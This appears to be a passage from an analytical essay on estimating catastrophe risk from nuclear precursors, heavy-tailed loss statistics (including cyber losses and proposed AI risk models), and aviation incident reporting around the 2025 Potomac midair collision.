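For 1980 and 1981, Cottrell and colleagues estimated $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ per reactor-year, about a fourteenth of the revised earlier figure. The number of precursors per reactor-year had hardly changed, but their scores were lower. Part of the fall is due to the absence of an accident in those two years. If Three Mile Island made up half of the earlier figure, the contribution from near misses alone fell by a factor of about seven. Cottrell and colleagues treated the fall only as a sign of a downward trend.

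Their numbers also depended on judgement. When a safety system had failed, the analysts estimated how likely the crew was to get it working in time, and on that basis counted it as between 0.04 and 0.58 of a failure. From 1969 to 1981 they found eight failures of the backup feedwater supply at pressurised-water reactors, the more common of the two American types. The one at Three Mile Island, where closed valves blocked the flow, counted as 0.12. Together the eight counted as 2.14 failures in an estimated 7,862 demands, a failure probability of $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$. Without the adjustment, the probability would be almost four times as high.

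The NRC's reports for 1984 to 1986 showed only how many precursors fell into each range of scores, not an average core damage rate. In reply to an October 1991 request, NRC staff wrote that they trusted the downward trend in the summed scores since the 1970s but that the rate itself was very uncertain.

### A test against real accidents

The worldwide record is long enough for a rough test. Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years at commercial power stations: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is a rate of $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$.

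International guidelines call for a core damage rate of at most $10^{-4}$ a year at older plants and $10^{-5}$ at new ones. Because one earthquake and tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, they can be counted as a single accident, which brings the historical total to three. If every reactor had met the older standard exactly, the chance of three or more accidents would have been 19%. At the newer standard it would have been about 1 in 2,000. Treating the Fukushima meltdowns as independent raises the total to five, and the chance of five or more is about 2% at the older standard and less than one in a million at the newer one. The historical record is therefore compatible with the older standard, but not with a claim that reactors were always as safe as new ones are supposed to be.

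Wheatley and colleagues also estimated precursor-based rates for four regions, and listed the contribution of the major accidents separately. Multiplying the remaining rates by the reactor-years gives the number of accidents that the near misses alone would lead one to expect:

| Region | Reactor-years | Accidents expected from near misses | Accidents that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
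| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 0.4 | 3 (all at Fukushima Daiichi) |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Total | 14,900 | 3.2 | 5 (at three sites) |

The third row leaves out the near misses at Fukushima Daini, a neighbouring plant that the same tsunami flooded. One of its four outside power lines survived, and its crew prevented core damage. Including these near misses would add about 0.4.

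The agreement is encouraging, but three accident sites are a small sample. If Fukushima counts once, the test can rule out only sums more than about five times too high or three times too low, so it could miss a fourfold excess from double counting. The scores for events outside the United States are also very rough, because the ETH Zürich group converted them from the International Nuclear Event Scale, which rates events by severity from 0 to 7.

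For the United States since 1980, the precursor estimate is $6 \times 10^{-5}$ per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues take their results as support for the plants' own risk models, which now give rates below $10^{-4}$ and in some cases perhaps as low as $10^{-5}$. But the two kinds of estimate are not independent, because precursor analysts use similar models for every barrier that did not fail. If those models overestimate how reliable the barriers are, both estimates will be too low.

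How accurate the rate must be depends on its use. Wheatley and colleagues multiply a rate of $10^{-4}$ nuclear accidents per reactor-year by an average cost of \$100 billion per accident to get an expected cost of \$10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the true rate were three times higher, the cost would still be only about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the same error could change whether a plant is judged to meet a safety limit.

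### Missing paths and dominant events

About 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 followed paths that the NRC's risk models did not contain, according to an NRC paper that Wheatley and colleagues cite. New paths were therefore still appearing decades after the first risk assessment, but the 30% is a share of events and does not mean that the models missed 30% of the risk. The problem was larger at the beginning. In 1980 and 1981, sequences that did not fit the standard event trees contributed about 47% of the estimate for pressurised-water reactors.

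Summing precursors has an advantage over using a model alone, because an analyst can build a new event tree for an unexpected event and add its score to the total. But a path to catastrophe adds nothing to the total until part of it has happened and somebody has recognised it.

In *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022) built one adaptable model for each of the two main reactor types, so that analysts could score events in different countries on the same scale. They also added types of failure that plant models often omit, such as harmful actions by operators and shared causes that disable several systems across a plant. They estimated the likelihood of these failures partly from how often they occur in ETH Zürich's database of nuclear events. Analysts who then use the models to score events from the same database will again count some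 failures twice.

A few events also dominate the total. In the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) attributes about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors of 2015 to 2024 to two of them, both losses of outside power. On average, each of the two carried as much risk as about 67 of the other 72 combined, so preventing dozens of typical precursors would not have changed the total much.

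The sum is therefore much less certain than you would expect from a record of 74 events. If two such events happened in ten years, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.24 to 7.2. With scores of the same size, the lower number would make the total risk about 43% of the actual figure, and the higher number would make it 2.7 times as large.

The NRC still adds up the scores each year but publishes the total as an index of risk across its plants rather than as a forecast of accidents. Hunter found no significant trend in the index over the decade. Two events supplied most of the total, so even a large change in safety could have gone undetected.

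## Estimating catastrophe from the size of past losses

A few large events also dominate most records of actual losses, whether from fires, hacking or reactor accidents. Statisticians can fit a curve to such a record and extend it to estimate the probability of a larger loss, without drawing event trees.

This method is attractive because nobody has to foresee how the catastrophe will happen. If an accident happens in a way that no risk model includes, it still costs money and so enters the loss record. The record also includes losses from common-cause failures, operators' mistakes and unlucky timing, each of which a precursor analyst has to estimate separately.

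This method uses small losses in place of near misses, so it leaves out any near miss that caused no loss. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) defends the use of small losses by comparison with earthquakes. Seismologists would have missed the law relating earthquake size to frequency if they had studied only the few largest earthquakes.

Some nuclear experts object that every reactor is different and every accident changes the industry, so there is no stable risk to measure. In a 2015 preprint on nuclear accident costs, the same three authors reply that insured people and firms also learn from accidents, yet actuaries find stable patterns in their claims. The reply is more convincing for car insurance, with its millions of claims, than for nuclear power, which has about one large loss a year.

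### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed record of losses, one or two entries can make up half the total, whereas the tallest of a thousand people adds almost nothing to their combined height. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Cyber Risk*, from a survey of cyber insurance sold through brokers in France. Claims came to 167% of premiums, but would have been only 85% without 4 of the 182 claims.

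The tail index ξ measures how heavy a tail is. Far out in the tail, each tenfold increase in loss size divides the probability of a loss at least that large by $10^{1/\xi}$. That factor is 100 if ξ is 0.5, 10 if ξ is 1, and about 3 if ξ is 2. Many authors use α = 1/ξ instead, so a small α means a heavy tail.

The variance is infinite if ξ is 0.5 or more, and the mean is also infinite if ξ is 1 or more. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give a simple example of an infinite mean: 1 divided by a random number between 0 and 1. Half of the results are below 2, but one in a thousand is above 1,000 and one in a million is above a million. The average never settles, however many results it includes, because eventually a new one is large enough to move it.

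No real loss is infinite, because the amount of money in the world is finite. Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models are still useful because they fit many loss records better than the alternatives. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds that no real dataset can prove that the mean is infinite. In practice, a fitted ξ above 1 is a warning that the average of past losses is a poor guide to the average of future losses.

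### Peaks over threshold

The standard way to estimate ξ is the peaks-over-threshold method. The analyst chooses a threshold, discards every loss below it, and fits this curve to the rest:

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi\,(x-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} \qquad (\xi > 0)$$

Here $X$ is the size of a loss, $u$ is the threshold, and $x$ is any size above it. The left-hand side is the probability that a loss exceeds $x$, given that it exceeds $u$. The scale σ, in dollars, determines how quickly this probability falls just above the threshold, and ξ how slowly it falls further out. Multiplying the probability by the number of losses above $u$ each year gives the yearly rate of losses above $x$.

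Analysts use this curve, called the generalised Pareto distribution, because of a theorem that Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s. For a very wide range of distributions, the losses above a threshold follow the curve more closely as the threshold rises. Analysts therefore don't need to know what produced the losses. But the theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be, and it assumes that all the losses come from one unchanging distribution.

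If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it is too high, few losses remain. As a rough guide, Chen and Wang suggest keeping the largest 1% to 5% of losses. Analysts also try many thresholds and look for a range where the estimate of ξ hardly changes.

### How the tail index changes the answer

Suppose that an invented operator of automated systems has 20 losses a year above \$1 million, and that σ is \$2 million. The operator wants to know how often to expect a loss above \$10 billion. If ξ is 0.5, the term in brackets is 1 + 0.5 × 9,999/2, or about 2,501. Raising it to the power −2 gives $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, and multiplying by 20 gives a rate of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ a year. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and other values of ξ:

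| Size of loss | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above \$10 million | 1.9 a year | 3.0 a year | 4.0 a year |
| Above \$100 million | once in 33 years | once in 5 years | once in 2 years |
| Above \$1 billion | once in 3,100 years | once in 90 years | once in 16 years |
| Above \$10 billion | once in 310,000 years | once in 1,600 years | once in 130 years |
| Yearly rate above \$10 billion | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $8 \times 10^{-3}$ |

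The highest rate is about twice the lowest for losses above \$10 million, of which the operator sees several a year, but about 2,500 times the lowest for losses above \$10 billion, which the operator has never seen.

The operator therefore needs to know ξ accurately. When an analyst estimates ξ and σ together from $n$ losses, the standard error of ξ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$. Five years of records contain 100 losses, so the standard error is 0.18 if the true ξ is 0.8. A typical 95% interval then runs from 0.45 to 1.15, which includes all three values in the table.

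The operator needs about 220 losses, or 11 years of records, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a ξ of 0.5 when the true value is 0.8. Ruling out 0.8 when the true value is 1.1 takes about 310 losses, or almost 16 years. Narrowing ξ to between 0.7 and 0.9 would take about 1,240 losses, or 62 years, and the rate of \$10 billion losses would still differ tenfold between the ends of that range.

Few automated systems stay the same for 11 years. There are usually too few losses since the last major software update to estimate ξ, but using the full record combines losses from several distributions.

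A hundred such operators could collect 220 losses in six weeks by pooling their records. But if they all run the same software, one fault can cause losses at many of them at once. If losses came in batches of five with a shared cause, the 220 losses would come from only 44 independent events.

Banks have faced the same shortage of data. Chen and Wang describe an analysis by Moscadelli (2004) of operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures, in eight lines of banking business. The best estimate implied an infinite mean in six of the eight, but the difference from a finite mean was statistically significant in only two.

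Road-safety researchers apply the same method to the gaps by which vehicles avoid colliding. Researchers can rarely wait to see whether an extrapolated rate was right, but software testers can check a prediction within hours. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) used a tool that looks for secret inputs that make a program do noticeably different amounts of work, a difference an attacker could use to guess a password. For one password checker, they fitted a tail with ξ = 0 to the 13 most extreme of the first 3,226 results.

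They predicted that the largest difference in the next 20,000 runs would be 73 instructions, with an interval from 48 to 99. The actual figure was 96, close to the upper limit. Their shorter-range predictions were worse. For the next 1,000 runs, the upper limit was 50 and the actual figure was 84. On larger programs, the method's estimates were between 33% and 207% too high. These predictions covered about six times as many runs as the data, whereas the invented operator would use five years of records to estimate a loss that happens once in 1,600 years.

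### The cost of nuclear accidents

The best-known use of this approach for a technological catastrophe is *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017). They searched published sources for accidents at reactors and elsewhere in the nuclear fuel cycle, such as fuel factories and waste stores. For each accident they estimated a total cost in 2013 dollars, including damage, evacuation, clean-up, lost output, legal claims and, in the preprint, \$6 million for each death. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

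They fitted the tail only to accidents that cost at least \$20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported. In the preprint, lowering the threshold below \$20 million made the tail look heavier, because many of the cheaper accidents were missing from the record. The estimate hardly changed for thresholds between \$20 million and \$1 billion.

The accidents since 1980 fit a Pareto distribution, $P(X > x \mid X > u) = (x/u)^{-\alpha}$, which is the generalised Pareto curve with σ fixed at ξ$u$. The estimate of α is 0.5 to 0.6, so ξ, which is 1/α, is between about 1.7 and 2, a much heavier tail than any in the invented case. The preprint had only 59 such accidents, but this curve has one unknown instead of two, and the standard error of α is about 0.07. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, which is very unlikely if this curve is the right one.

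Fukushima cost about \$166 billion, or 8,300 times the threshold. With α at 0.55, the chance that an accident above the threshold costs at least that much is $8{,}300^{-0.55}$, or 0.7%. The world's reactors have just over one accident a year above the threshold, so a loss at least as large as Fukushima's should happen about once in 120 years, with a 50% chance of one within 85 years. Wheatley and colleagues, using several models, estimate 60 to 150 years for the same 50% chance.

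For the assumed 388 reactors, that range corresponds to a rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ per reactor-year. The precursor-based estimate for American reactors since 1980 was higher, at $6 \times 10^{-5}$, but it was for core damage, which can cost far less than \$166 billion. The two results are therefore compatible, although they also cover different fleets.

Conditions were clearly not stable. The rate of accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards, and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the tail became much heavier. Better reporting of small accidents might explain the lower median, but not the heavier tail, which depends on a few very expensive accidents. The analysis therefore fitted the later period separately. It could not measure the effect of reforms after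 Fukushima, so its forecast assumes that they had no effect.

An infinite mean also makes it impossible to calculate an expected yearly cost without assuming a maximum loss. The preprint gives an expected cost of about \$1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about \$5.5 billion if the maximum is ten times higher. The record of past accidents doesn't show what the maximum is. Insurers avoid the problem by limiting what they pay, but governments or victims then have to pay the rest.

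### Dragon kings

The largest accidents may be even larger than this heavy tail predicts. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette uses "dragon king" for an event that is far larger than the rest and has a different origin. For example, the sizes of other French cities follow a power law, but Paris is much bigger than that law predicts.

The evidence is clearest for radiation. The preprint uses a scale on which each extra point means ten times as much radiation released. Of the 15 accidents above 3.5 points, four score between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. None of the other 11 scores above 5. The preprint compares a model with a single smooth tail to one that puts the largest accidents in a separate group, and the second fits significantly better (p = 0.04). It suggests that beyond a certain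 point an accident becomes uncontrollable, as one failure sets off others.

The evidence is weaker for cost. In the preprint, the test of the three most expensive accidents since 1980 gave a p-value of about 0.1. The preprint also describes the largest costs as still appearing to follow a straight line on its graph, as a Pareto tail would. The 2017 paper, which uses a revised dataset, reports a significant result for both cost and radiation.

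Such tests can easily find dragon kings that are not there. In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, Wheatley and Sornette (2015) simulated samples of 30 events that contained no dragon kings but had a somewhat heavier tail than the tests assume. A standard check missed the wrong assumption about half the time. The tests then found false dragon kings in 30% to 50% of samples, instead of the intended 10%. With only 15 accidents in the radiation data, a p-value of 0.04 is suggestive at best.

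If dragon kings exist, extending a curve from smaller losses underestimates the largest ones, and collecting more small losses will not correct this. In the preprint, the industry has a 1% chance of losing more than \$54 billion in total in a given year if the accident rate is low and there are no dragon kings, and the same chance of losing more than \$332 billion if the accident rate is higher and there are dragon kings.

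An event with its own mechanism may also have its own warning signs, which Wheatley and Sornette see as an advantage. To find those signs, researchers would have to study how accidents develop as well as what they cost. In their 2016 paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette call for a complete record of small and large nuclear events, including near misses, to measure how often the small ones escalate.

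### Cyber losses

Cyber losses are a closer comparison for narrow AI, and there are many more of them. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) studied three databases, one of which has 5,789 incidents since 2001 with a known financial loss, and found an infinite mean and variance in most cases. Chen and Wang cite earlier fits with α between 0.6 and 0.7, which makes ξ about 1.4 to 1.7. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) used peaks over threshold to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks".

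Eling and colleagues note, however, that Woods and colleagues (2021) got a better fit from a gamma distribution, which is skewed but not heavy-tailed. Even a large database contains few losses large enough to help settle this kind of disagreement. The largest 5% of the 5,789 losses, for example, would number about 290.

The data are also incomplete. The database gives a financial loss for only about 5% to 10% of incidents in each category. On average, 182 days pass before anyone notices an incident, and another 836 before it enters the database. To test whether the database over-represents large losses, Eling and colleagues compared incidents from just before and just after American states began to require firms to disclose data breaches, and found no consistent difference. This is some evidence that large losses are not over-represented among the breaches in the database, but it does not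 show that incidents with a recorded loss resemble the many without one.

After correcting for the delays, Eling and colleagues found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades and that the tail of their loss distribution had become heavier. A curve fitted to the whole period would therefore understate the current danger.

Cyber losses also depend on one another, because victims share software. Lopez and colleagues describe the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which used a known flaw in Microsoft's operating system to hit about 300,000 computers in 150 countries within a week, at an estimated cost of \$2 billion. An insurer that treated each victim's loss as independent would greatly underestimate the chance of so many claims at once. The failure of a large cloud provider could also cause many simultaneous claims. Analysts can count all the losses from one cause as a single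 event, as Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette did for Fukushima, but this leaves fewer events from which to estimate the tail.

### Two proposals for AI

For AI itself, there is too little data on the severity of failures to fit a tail directly. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a loss distribution from a similar technology and adding a heavier tail. The probability of a loss above $x$ becomes

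$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{old}}(X > x) + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{tail}}(X > x)$$

where $P_{\text{old}}$ comes from the older technology, ε is a small probability of an extreme failure, and $P_{\text{tail}}$ is a heavy-tailed curve such as the generalised Pareto.

Perrier simulates an invented delivery business that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. Each AI system has a small chance, about 2% for forecasting and picking, of following a separate "extreme" distribution. In one simulation, full automation reduced the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In a second simulation, which models how each stage moves between working and failed states, automation worsened both the average and the worst outcomes.

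These simulations use no AI loss data, and Perrier included the extreme failures by assumption, so the results do not show that AI losses have a heavier tail. The numbers are only illustrative, and some do not have the intended effect. For example, the forecaster's "extreme" errors average 3.7 percentage points, although its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

Borrowing data can be reasonable for estimating ordinary performance, as when doctors used the record of an old contrast agent to judge a new one, but it helps much less with catastrophes. At very large losses, the part of the formula based on borrowed data is close to zero, and almost all of the probability comes from ε and ξ, which Perrier would have experts choose. If one expert set ξ at 0.5 and another at 1.1, their rates for the invented operator's \$10 billion loss would differ 2,500-fold, however good the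 borrowed data were.

Perrier suggests updating these choices as data on AI failures accumulate. That would make the method empirical, but slowly. If ε is 2%, a thousand observations include only about 20 extreme failures. Even if analysts identified all 20, their estimate of ξ would have a standard error of about 0.4, assuming a true value of 0.8.

The other proposal, Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), is purely theoretical. It assumes that some control parameter $c$, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system, varies at random. Below a critical value $c_0$ the system is safe and the loss is zero. Above it the system jumps to a different state, and the loss $Y$ grows with the distance past the threshold. If $Y = A(c-c_0)^k$, where $A$ and $k$ are positive constants, then

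$$P(Y > y) = P\left(c > c_0 + (y/A)^{1/k}\right)$$

The tail of the losses therefore depends on the tail of $c$. If the probability of a large $c$ falls as a power law with exponent $a$, the losses have a heavy tail with $\xi = k/a$. If $c$ follows a bell curve, the losses do not follow a power law, and if $c$ has a maximum, so does the loss. A sudden jump produces a heavy tail only with a further assumption about $c$, and Perrier offers no measurements of $c$ to support one.

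The proof is also inconsistent, because it first assumes that larger losses require ever smaller steps past the threshold and later derives that they require ever larger ones. Under the first assumption, the formula gives unlimited losses the same probability as crossing the threshold at all, so it is not a power law.

The model still illustrates how a loss record could give no warning. If an AI system behaved this way, its record before the first crossing would contain only zeros, and the peaks-over-threshold method would have no losses to fit. An operator could foresee the danger only by knowing which parameter to measure and roughly what its critical value was.

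## Aviation reports as warnings, not measurements

Pilots and air traffic controllers often notice a danger before it causes any loss. American aviation has collected their reports for fifty years, mainly to find and fix hazards rather than to calculate the chance of a crash. The midair collision over Washington in January 2025 is a hard test of this approach, because pilots and controllers had been reporting the hazard for years.

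### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such reports nationally. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, so pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish anyone, to act as a "third party". The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it.

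Tamuz explains that if a pilot reports a possible violation within ten days, the FAA can still take action but will not suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA may not tell the FAA who was involved in an incident, and the FAA may not ask NASA for this information.

Retired pilots and controllers read the reports. They look first for anything urgent and, according to ASRS's *program briefing*, send alerts to people who can correct the problem. They can call the person who filed a report for more details before they remove everything that could identify that person or the airline. They also search the database for similar events, brief the FAA, and describe instructive cases in a newsletter called *Callback*, but they cannot order anyone to make changes.

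Because the analysts remove the airline's name, nobody can use ASRS to find a problem at a particular airline. Many airlines therefore run their own reporting programmes, in which managers, union representatives and FAA staff review the reports together and can get the airline to change its procedures.

### The case for leaving out probabilities

A report can lead to a fix even if nobody knows how often the problem occurs or how many crashes it would cause. For example, ASRS reports showed that drinking coffee in the cockpit could dangerously distract a crew, and regulators responded with "sterile cockpit" rules against such distractions.

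Reports can also reveal dangers that nobody has thought to measure. ASRS accepts anything a reporter considers unsafe, whereas an automatic monitor detects only what its designers have defined. Tamuz describes a near miss over New York's La Guardia airport that controllers did not report to the FAA because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. Nuclear risk models have a similar weakness, because they leave out the paths that some precursors followed.

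Finally, using the reports as a measurement could make them less reliable. If a control tower's safety score depended on its number of reports, its managers would have a reason to discourage reporting. A former quality-control specialist at Washington's Reagan National airport told investigators that managers there often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". A badly run tower could then have fewer reports than a well-run one.

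### Why report counts are not rates

The FAA gives several reasons for not treating ASRS counts as rates. Nobody investigates most of the reports, and witnesses make mistakes. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Some people report mainly to protect themselves, while others don't report because they have never heard of the system or consider the event too minor. The FAA concludes that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", but can be very effective for identifying hazards and precursors.

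NASA's *Supporting Statement* from September 2025 gives an upper estimate of about 126,000 ASRS reports a year. Airlines forward 85% of these from their own programmes, so the total could change sharply if a large airline started or stopped forwarding its reports, even if flying were as safe as before.

From April 2001 to December 2004, NASA surveyed pilots to try to measure actual incident rates. A survey can reach pilots who had no incidents as well as those who did. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a National Research Council committee reviewed the project and concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends.

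### What flight recorders and radar add

Flight recorders and radar do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. They also cover uneventful flights, which gives analysts the exposure data they need to calculate a rate. Tamuz points out that automatic systems count events more reliably than people do but reveal less about the causes. Radar can show that two aircraft passed 400 feet apart, but not whether the pilots could see each other.

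Recorded data can also be misleading. Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, issues an instruction to climb or descend. From February 2020 to February 2025, aircraft near Reagan National received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, so the airport looked safer than average.

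However, the system does not give these instructions to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, because they would cause too many false alarms there. The rate therefore left out the last part of every approach, where the 2025 collision happened. The system still gives its milder traffic warnings at that height, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them for later analysis.

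### Ranking events by what could have happened

With thousands of events on file, analysts must decide which to examine first. An industry group, Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), designed a ranking for airlines based on two questions: how bad could the outcome credibly have been if the event had turned into an accident, and how effective were the remaining barriers? The analyst chooses one of four levels for each answer, and a grid converts the pair into a score between 1 and 2,500. The second question resembles the one nuclear analysts answer with a CCDP, but it requires only a judgement.

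In an ASRS report from April 2024, for example, an airliner was about to land at Reagan National when its collision-avoidance system warned of a helicopter about 300 feet below. Two barriers had already failed, because the controller had not mentioned the helicopter and the crew never saw it. The credible outcome was a collision that would have killed everyone on both aircraft. An analyst could reasonably rank this event near the top, although the airliner landed normally.

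The FAA's method is more automatic. Its Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment tool, ARIA, uses radar data to calculate a risk index from how close two aircraft are, how close they will get, and how fast they are converging. Staff then review the encounters that pass a threshold. The index does not include the remaining barriers. In 2022 the FAA introduced a separate "barrier analysis review", but withdrew it for revision after three months and had not adopted it nationally by January 2026.

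### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Reagan National with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, which follows the east bank and had a maximum altitude of 200 feet near the airport. About five minutes before the two aircraft collided, the controller asked the airliner's crew to land on runway 33, whose approach crosses Route 4, instead of runway 1.

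The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, reports in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33. The gap was smaller further out over the river. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart, though some Army pilots assumed that it did.

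The main barrier against a collision was the helicopter crew's ability to see the airliner. Twice, the instructor on board told the controller that the airliner was in sight and got permission to stay clear of it visually. The controller was handling both helicopters and airliners that night, up to 12 aircraft at once. When the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button and blocked most of the message. The airliner's collision-avoidance system announced nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact, but the airliner was too low for the system to issue an instruction to climb. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people on board died.

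Controllers at the airport had known about this hazard for years. In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. The controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving this part of Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33. Members remembered no formal reply, though one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no record of the proposal or a response.

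In 2022 the group suggested marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA rejected the idea because the agency uses the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground.

The NTSB also read 13 ASRS reports from 2010 to 2024 about close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Pilots and controllers had complained of poor radio communication, one controller doing two jobs, helicopters flying too high, and conflicts on the approach to runway 33, all of which featured in the 2025 accident.

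### Checking the counts

In March 2025 the NTSB announced that there had been 15,214 "close-proximity events" near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. FlightGlobal quotes Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, as saying that this figure came from a voluntary reporting system. The final report shows that it came from radar. People had reported far fewer events:

| Source | What it counted near Reagan National | Period | Events | Per year |
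|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
| Radar | Within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | Same | 210 | 65 |
| Radar | Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Same | 85 | 26 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
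| Controllers' mandatory reports | Same | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Same | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| ASRS database | Same | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | Any near miss | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The largest count, 15,214, is so high because it includes separations of up to a nautical mile, or about 6,076 feet. Many of these helicopters may have been passing safely with the airliner in view. The two narrower radar counts are included in the 15,214 and may overlap, so at most 295 events, or 1.9%, met either of the stricter definitions. The 85 events in the strictest vertical band amount to about one in every 11,000 take-offs and landings by commercial aircraft, or 0.009%. The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, which does not match its own totals.

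Another radar analysis covered only helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 and found 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025. The NTSB gives an average of 5.6 a month, which suggests that the data covered only about 62 of those 86 months. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) says that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted, which is partly why the NTSB set up a group to examine the data.

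The number of reports differs even more. Airline pilots filed about eight times as many reports a year as controllers filed voluntarily. Army pilots filed none, so an analyst with only the Army's records would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

The NTSB concluded that the FAA had the information to identify the risk but failed to recognise and reduce it. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy explains that ARIA flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff checked them mainly for broken rules and classified none as a near midair collision. According to the Washington Examiner, Price told the NTSB's board that the FAA had largely looked at events one at a time, so "the pattern was missed".

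Other data went unused. Radar records from January 2024 to January 2025 show that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The FAA had not used its radar data to check whether helicopters stayed below the limit, and the Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

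Tamuz describes how ASRS analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. The information did not reach the right people at the FAA, which took no corrective action until after several accidents.

### Would a risk threshold have helped?

The Washington case supports using reports without probabilities, at least for finding hazards. The controllers identified the location and proposed a sensible remedy more than a decade before the accident. In March 2025 the FAA removed that section of Route 4 from its charts without needing a collision probability to justify the change. A scale drawing of the approach was enough to show the 75-foot gap. The FAA's indicators of collision risk had not flagged the airport, partly because they combined all its traffic.

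But this is one accident, and investigators searched for warnings after they knew where it had happened. Other airports may have equally worrying records and never have a collision. A fairer test is to search before an accident. The FAA has since used flight data to review helicopter routes at other airports and identified hazards there.

The argument for estimating a probability is that it might have forced someone to respond to the controllers. The strictest radar count gives 26 very close encounters a year. If one in 10,000 ended in a collision, this airport would have a collision about every 380 years, which may sound tolerable. But if all 257 airports in the FAA's comparison had the same risk, there would be a collision at one of them about every 18 months. An official who saw that figure would have found it hard to leave the route where it was.

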